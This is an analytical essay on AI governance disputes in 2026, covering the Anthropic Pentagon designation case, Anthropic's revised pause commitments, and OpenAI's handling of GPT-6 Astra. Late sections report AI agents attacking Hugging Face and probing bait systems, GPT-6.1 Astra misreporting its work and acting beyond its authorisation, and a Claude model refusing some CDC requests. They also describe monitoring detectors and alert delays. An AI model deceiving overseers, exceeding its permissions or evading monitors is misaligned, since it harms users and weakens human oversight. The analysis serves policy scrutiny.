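Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo's date, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by a company they were still trying to hire.

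The government argued that it was acting as a customer, a role in which courts give it more freedom to respond to what its contractors say. Lin held that this freedom didn't apply because Trump and Hegseth had used sovereign power, not just the contractual power to end a contract, when they banned Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it. She said the measures would have failed even under the more lenient test because they went far beyond what any plausible fear that Anthropic might tamper with its model could justify. She also found that officials had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

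The D.C. Circuit majority saw the same events differently, attributing the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and finding no connection with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The judges held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, and that the statute didn't require hostile intent by the supplier. They agreed that the department had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

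The majority relied on two incidents that look like weak evidence in light of the district court's record. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

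A larger difficulty is that developers also train other models to refuse some requests. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If the possibility of refusal makes Claude a supply chain risk, competing models would seem to be supply chain risks too.

Together, the rulings protect a company that argues publicly for strict limits much more than one whose limits might get in the military's way. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

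### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

OpenAI's published limits are close to the ones the department had rejected. In its principles of 8 July, OpenAI says that its defence contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The limit on automated decisions goes beyond Anthropic's two exclusions.

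It's unclear how these bans fit with Hegseth's order that every contract permit any lawful use. They might prohibit only what the law or the department's policy already prohibits, in which case the department gave up nothing. OpenAI may also have left the department to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or "directing" a weapon. It says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", which is more deferential than Anthropic's position.

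### Permission, purchase and compulsion

As a lawmaker, the government can permit a use. If Congress lets agencies buy location data without a warrant, an agency that does so breaks no law, but that permission does not require any company to analyse the data.

As a customer, the government can set its own terms and switch suppliers if one refuses them. Nobody in the dispute denied this. Amodei called it the department's "prerogative" and offered to help with the move to another supplier. Lin's injunction did not require the department to use Claude. By September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

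Compulsion goes further, because it leaves the supplier worse off than if the government had bought something else. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act would have been compulsion, though Hegseth never carried out that threat. Telling every military contractor to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic was also compulsion. Contractors would have had to stop using Claude even for tasks unrelated to their military work, such as writing a holiday schedule.

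The remaining designation is harder to classify. A customer may reasonably specify which components go into the products it buys, and excluding Claude from defence contracts resembles that. But an ordinary customer can't officially declare a supplier a danger to national security. If the department only wanted a model without restrictions, it could have ended its contracts with Anthropic and required its suppliers to stop using Claude in their defence work, without making that declaration.

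### The case for leaving it to elected officials

The best argument against Anthropic is democratic. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do and answer for the results. Nobody elected Amodei, yet because he thought the law was out of date, he wanted to refuse to allow a use that he acknowledged might be legal. The case for letting governments set risk thresholds uses the same reasoning.

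The argument is stronger when the military depends on the model. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, and a force that has built its planning around one model can't replace it quickly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael argued more bluntly on CNBC on 20 November that a supplier whose terms rule out weapons development is of little use to a department whose suppliers build weapons (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The terms in the court record were narrower than he suggested, since Anthropic had held out over only two uses.

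Anthropic's limit applied only to its own product, so it didn't stop the military from using another company's model, or one of its own, for any lawful purpose. Democratic authority gives officials a strong claim to set the maximum risk that companies may impose on the public, but it doesn't follow that a company must help with everything below that maximum. The department had also accepted the exclusions for two years, and Hegseth said it had many other vendors.

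This reply would be weaker if there were no other vendors. If only three companies made adequate models and all three refused a lawful use that the country urgently needed, their executives could effectively veto it. Congress could then, after public debate, pass a law requiring the companies to supply models for that use, with defined conditions and a right to challenge an order in court. This would also be compulsion, but elected legislators would have chosen it openly, so the democratic argument would support it much more strongly than a penalty that an official improvises on social media.

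## Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy: thresholds that depend on what competitors do

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline over military use, the company replaced its main safety policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It now promises to delay a model only in certain situations, which depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is and how careful they are.

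### The earlier promise to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy matched capability thresholds with sets of required safeguards, known as AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. For example, if the safeguards against biological weapons needed another three months, Anthropic would have had to wait, regardless of what OpenAI was doing.

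This promise was less absolute than people often describe it. In a footnote to the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards, but only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

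### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic has amended version 3 four times. The latest amendment, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still cited it as the current policy on 12 November.

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do alone and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

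The gap between the lists is clearest for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thinks every developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing such a model wouldn't make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require "SL4" security, a RAND Corporation standard for stopping most operations by the leading state hackers. On its own, Anthropic promises to advise policymakers and to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to the most likely routes to such weapons, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4.

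Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
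| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises leave large gaps. A model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate AI research would trigger neither promise to delay. A single careless competitor with a highly capable model also releases Anthropic from both promises, because Anthropic then has no lead and not all its competitors are careful. A secretive competitor has the same effect, because Anthropic needs strong evidence that its competitors are careful before it has to match them.

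Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

Anthropic has also added a requirement that it publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, the report also needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

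### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own produce a bad result for everyone. The public cares about the total risk from AI, and Anthropic controls only part of it. If Anthropic paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

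In November, Anthropic's chief executive added a strategic reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best when the company setting the example is ahead of its competitors. He also rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose the benefits and, he believes, developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

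Critics reply that a promise to pause is valuable because it holds even when pausing is expensive. Every developer has competitors, so a company that will pause only if its competitors do may never pause. If Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on competitors' promises, it could have said so in 2023, before employees and legislators relied on it. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and the old footnote already allowed for that situation.

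Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, alongside its $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises Amodei's reply as a defence of the new policy's flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but kept them from the general public until June, and so probably gave up much of its lead. Anthropic made most of that real sacrifice under the new policy, but it did so voluntarily, so outsiders can't count on it to make a similar one again.

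### The pause as a game

A simple game shows why a developer might refuse to pause alone. Two developers each choose either to continue or to pause until their safeguards are ready. They share a market worth 20 points. If both make the same choice, each gets 10. If only one pauses, it gets 1 and its rival gets 19.

A disaster would cost each developer 500 points. Its probability is 2% if both continue and 0.2% if both pause. If only one pauses, most dangerous users switch to the other's model, so the probability falls only to 1.8%. Each developer's payoff is its market share minus its expected loss from a disaster:

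| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer continues** | Careful 0, rival 0 | Careful 10, rival −8 |
| **Careful developer pauses** | Careful −8, rival 10 | Careful 9, rival 9 |

If the careful developer pauses alone, it loses 9 points of market share and avoids 1 point of expected loss, so it ends up 8 points worse off than if it had continued. Even if its rival pauses, it gets 10 points by continuing and only 9 by pausing. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 0 points, although each would get 9 if both paused.

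A common rule that made both developers pause would keep either from losing market share, because neither could take the other's customers. A fine of just over 1 point would stop a developer from breaking a joint pause, but the fine would have to exceed 8 points to make a developer pause even when it expects its rival to break the rule.

If a developer gained less by continuing while its rival paused, a fine might not be needed. Suppose customers are loyal, so a developer that pauses alone keeps 4 points and its rival gets 16. A developer whose rival pauses now does better by pausing too, since it gets 9 points instead of 7. Neither would pause first, but each would pause if it could be sure the other would. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could work well here, as long as developers can verify each other's safeguards.

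### When the argument fails

The result changes if the careful developer is far ahead. Suppose its rival is a year behind, so the careful developer loses no customers in a short pause, and its own model causes most of the risk. If pausing cuts the probability of disaster to 0.4%, the careful developer gets 10 − 2 = 8 points by pausing alone and nothing by continuing. Anthropic still promises to delay in this case, though it decides for itself whether it has a significant lead.

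The argument is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal who can't use one company's model can switch to another's, but a company that loses control of its own model creates a separate danger. If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control, and one of them pauses, the total risk falls from about 2% to 1%. The pausing company would still lose money, but it could no longer say that its pause made little difference. This seems a serious problem for Anthropic's reasoning, because its promises to delay cover only models that could automate AI research, where loss of control is a central worry.

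The table also shows only the companies' payoffs. For the public, cutting the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 2% to 1.8% saves 2,000 expected lives, which most people would think worth one company's market share. Anthropic would answer that its position also saves lives, because it uses that position to do safety research and influence other companies. If losing its position raised the chance of a disaster from the rival's model by 0.2 percentage points, the pause would have no benefit. Much of the disagreement depends on the size of that effect, which nobody has measured.

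Finally, the game assumes that a lone pause wouldn't change what the rival does. Amodei's Race to the Top assumes that competitors copy good practices, and they sometimes have. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI made the same promise. Anthropic can argue that competitors copy cheap measures and ignore expensive ones. That may well be true, but then the Race to the Top won't produce the most expensive safeguards, so somebody has to require them.

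### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Anthropic soon had to consider how its new promises applied in practice. It considers its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and this faster progress is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further. If AI training normally became nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

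In July, Anthropic revised the definition to exclude cases where AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. In August, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

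On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Using forecasts makes sense, because a company that waits for proof of acceleration may act too late. But Zinner notes that readers can't see enough of the forecasts to judge them. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", which left open whether it had a lead that would oblige it to delay.

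On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. It would start its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) in January instead of November, and would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. So Anthropic was able to pause alone for at least six weeks, and the pause was apparently useful.

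Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference illustrates the new policy, since the wait Anthropic accepts on its own is less than a quarter of the shortest one it recommends for everybody.

### Marginal risk and other developers' clauses

Anthropic had defended Fable 5 on the basis of its marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of models already on the market. In its policy, Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If two developers each treat the other's risk as unavoidable, each can use the other's model to excuse its own, even though they could avoid both risks by acting together.

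Other developers have competitor clauses too, with different conditions.

| Developer and version | When competitors matter | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk across the industry is high, but Anthropic's share is relatively low | Go ahead | The board and the trust approve, and the report covers competitors, benefits and Anthropic's efforts to get regulation |
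| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires | Overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its recommended measures | No specific test |

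OpenAI's conditions are the most precise, but they could still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 80. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 85 and still have better protection than the competitor, although 15 attempts would now succeed instead of 1. It would have to argue that this added little overall risk because attackers could already use the competitor's model. If the competitor then improved its safeguards to stop 95, OpenAI would be the easier target until it restored its own.

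Google DeepMind's reasoning is closer to Anthropic's. It argues that some measures lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, so it treats them as recommendations for the whole industry. The argument is convincing for protection against theft, since thieves need to steal only one model of a given ability, but less convincing for measures that prevent a company from losing control of its own model.

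In its February 2025 framework, Meta set a threshold that depends on what other developers' models can do. It reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Once one developer has released such a model, later models with the same ability do not uniquely enable that outcome.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose ten models on the market each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 10 in 10,000. Each new release then raises the total by 10%, which its developer considers negligible.

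| Release | Added by this release (per 10,000) | Total (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10.0 |
| 1st | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 16.1 |
| 10th | 2.4 | 25.9 |
| 20th | 6.1 | 67.3 |
| 24th | 9.0 | 98.5 |

If developers together release one model every two months, and each model raises the existing risk by a tenth, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100 in four years. Every developer could still truthfully say that its own model added only a tenth. The eighth release would exceed a limit of 2 in 1,000 on the total yearly risk.

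European transport engineers have a stricter rule. The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which appears in the European railway standard EN 50126, requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Even a small increase in overall risk, such as a new metro line being 10% more dangerous than the last one, would break this rule.

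Under this principle, none of the new AI models could add more than 1 in 10,000, the same as each existing model. If every release replaced an old model, the total would stay at 10 in 10,000. If all the old models stayed in use, 24 releases would raise it to 34, only about a third of the total in the table. The principle suits railways better because a new train usually replaces an old one, while nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are public. The principle also assumes that the existing system is acceptably safe, and AI developers can't check this against accident records as railway engineers can.

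Anthropic partly addresses the accumulation of risk by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Readers of its Risk Reports could then see the total risk rising, but Anthropic hasn't set a level of total risk at which it would stop.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

If pausing alone puts a developer at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is a law that applies to every developer. Anthropic proposed one in June 2026, called the Advanced AI Framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply to developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which California's revenue threshold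 would miss.

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings.

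A model could be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could halt a model.

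These figures resemble those in California's SB 53, but California uses them to determine which harms a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine how bad things must get before the government can step in. A sensible threshold for planning may be far too high for intervention. The word "imminent" raises the threshold further. A judge might refuse to suspend a model with a 1-in-100 chance of enabling an epidemic that kills a million people three years later, even though the expected toll is 10,000 deaths.

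The draft would also have made it much harder for officials to take Fable 5 offline, as they did in June. Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge that a jailbreak threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion, despite Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same thing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments.

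Charlie Bullock of LawAI viewed the draft more favorably. In remarks that Zvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information. He agreed that its emergency and rulemaking powers were weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, but thought even someone who took safety seriously might limit such powers, since a president could abuse them to target a disfavored company. After the events of February and June, Anthropic had good reason to worry about such abuse.

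The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised changes in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the new wording would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", which sounds broader than the published draft. If Congress used that wording, a judge could act before a disaster was imminent.

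The October draft does little to solve the problem shown by the pause game. It would make all large developers test and report, but it wouldn't require them to reach a common level of safety before a release. A careful developer that paused to improve its safeguards would still pause alone and lose customers to a less careful one.

Amodei's November proposals come closer to a common rule. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. According to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wrote that a federal law should "primarily" be a floor that lets states go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from liability.

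Either version is still open to the fair objection that a developer is drafting the limit on its own conduct. Anthropic benefits from a high threshold for intervention, and lawmakers may treat its figures as the starting point for negotiation. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Congress can still choose the figures itself, ideally after asking Anthropic what probability of such a disaster it already accepts.

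## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: a company applying its own critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI halted some work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level, and it released the model that month with its strongest hacking functions restricted. No government had ordered any of these steps. Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, without saying that the new model had crossed any written threshold.

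### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches a level for hacking if it has either of the two abilities listed below.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First ability | Automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks, without human help |
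| Second ability | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal |
| Needed during development | Security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Needed before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own | The same, to a higher standard |
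| Needed before release | Safeguards against misuse | The same, to a higher standard |

A High model makes existing kinds of attack easier and more common, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. A Critical model could do this before any customer uses it, for example by attacking OpenAI's own systems, so the stricter safeguards start during development.

OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of suitable safeguards only for High. OpenAI can therefore end a halt by writing the missing standard itself, and it didn't promise to publish that standard or seek outside approval for it. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

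OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and can act without waiting for its advice. The board of directors can reverse the leaders' decisions.

### What OpenAI did and what it had to do

The table compares each step with OpenAI's framework and with the laws of California and the EU, where OpenAI has legal duties related to severe risk.

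| Step in 2026 | Preparedness Framework | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face attack | No rule on pausing after an incident | No express duty to pause |
| 7 August: announces that it can't rule out Critical | Allowed, but not required this early | No duty to announce |
| 7 August: pauses Astra work that lacks new security controls | Required extra safeguards, and arguably a full halt | EU duty to reduce risk, though its reach before release is unclear |
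| 1 September: designates Astra as Critical | Required a decision before release | Both require an assessment, but OpenAI defines the level |
| September: releases Astra with restricted hacking functions | Required sufficient safeguards and allowed this method | No approval needed, but OpenAI must follow its legal framework and justify the release to the EU |
| 28 September: shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cited no rule | No known requirement |

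The third row is the most debatable. Based on a few days of tests and on expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection against theft of the model. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet these requirements, while other work continued.

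The framework requires additional safeguards during development even when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, so the company had to add some. Whether it had to stop all development depends on when Astra counted as Critical. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. If it had applied the same caution in August, Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August, and OpenAI would have had to halt its development until the Critical standard existed. OpenAI could argue that its new security requirements were that standard, but it hadn't finished moving its work over to them, and the framework doesn't specify how complete a standard must be.

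### The training pauses

OpenAI had already paused some training for a different reason. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and expand its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical.

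Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol was, and it had reached only High. So a model that didn't need the framework's strictest safeguards during development had helped break into another company. The framework concerns much larger harms, with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even so, the attack suggests that requiring strong containment only at Critical is too late, because a model can escape before it is able to cause a disaster that large.

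OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

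An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour. That delay may be too long to stop an attack in progress, but it is much better than finding out days later. The monitoring is also expensive for OpenAI, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

### The evidence for the Critical designation

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

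Experts then assessed Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), opening a single file in the browser let Astra's attack break out and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't neatly match the written definition. The first route to Critical requires attacks of all severity levels on "many" critical systems, but the published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on all the evidence together, not on a particular score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, had called the Critical level for hacking "extremely high". OpenAI might have kept Astra at High for longer by reading "many" strictly, so it deserves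 credit for choosing the more cautious reading.

### Releasing a Critical model

The framework allows the release of a model that reaches Critical if its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI decided that Astra's were. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. The framework lists restricting access to trusted users as one way to control misuse, alongside training the model to refuse and monitoring what people do with it.

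For everyone else, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers made 100,000 such attempts in a year and Astra performed as it did in the tests, it would comply with 8,500. If classifiers and account bans then stopped 99% of those, 85 would succeed. To know whether 85 is acceptable, OpenAI would need an estimate of the harm each could cause and a limit on the total harm. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" sets no such limit. The 2025 critique made a similar complaint about High, where it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

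OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left nearby systems open as bait. Sol tried to access them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, though finding no attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. A model might also recognise the bait.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards might slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

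### The promise missing from the legal framework

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has separate documents for its own policy and for the law. It published the legal document in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and to summarise its framework under the EU Code of Practice. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

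The highest hacking tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but this legal document omits the promise to halt development at that level. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and a model within those levels "may be approved for continued development". A reader could infer that development must stop if a model exceeds them, but the Preparedness Framework states this much more clearly.

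If OpenAI did break its promise to halt in August, California's Attorney General would have to argue that the Preparedness Framework is also enforceable under SB 53. That argument seems stronger than it would be against Anthropic's voluntary policy, because the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53 says the two frameworks "together" set out its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases. OpenAI could reply that only the SB 53 document counts.

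The legal document also covers much smaller disasters, including those with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, yet its highest hacking tier is the same. An ability threshold meant to prevent a $300 billion disaster would probably be too high to prevent a $1 billion one, since a less capable model could cause the smaller loss. OpenAI doesn't explain how one threshold can serve both purposes.

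### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up at obstacles. The new version was less lazy than earlier models.

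According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

None of these statements mentions a written threshold. The Preparedness Framework has no level for exceeding a user's instructions. Once a model reaches High for hacking, the framework requires safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. Evidence that the model follows instructions and avoids deception is one way to show that those safeguards are adequate, but the framework sets no acceptable failure rate for either, and OpenAI can rely on monitoring instead. The legal framework's tiers for loss of control measure whether a model can evade oversight,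 not how often it oversteps its task.

The decision therefore looks like a judgement that the model was worse than its predecessor in ways that mattered. OpenAI may have had an internal limit, but it hasn't published one. Suppose it had said that a model must not act without authorisation in more than 1 of 1,000 difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had acted without authorisation in 1 of 200. Outsiders could then have asked whether 1 in 1,000 was strict enough and tested the next version against the same limit. Because it has published no limit, OpenAI could relax its standard for the next version without anyone outside the company noticing.

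The result is odd compared with the first Astra. OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest written threshold for hacking and withheld one for faults that have no written threshold. The two decisions may still be consistent, because a very capable model can be safe enough if it obeys its instructions and the company controls who uses it, while a slightly more capable one that ignores its instructions may not be. But someone relying on OpenAI's published levels would not have predicted which of the two models it would withhold.

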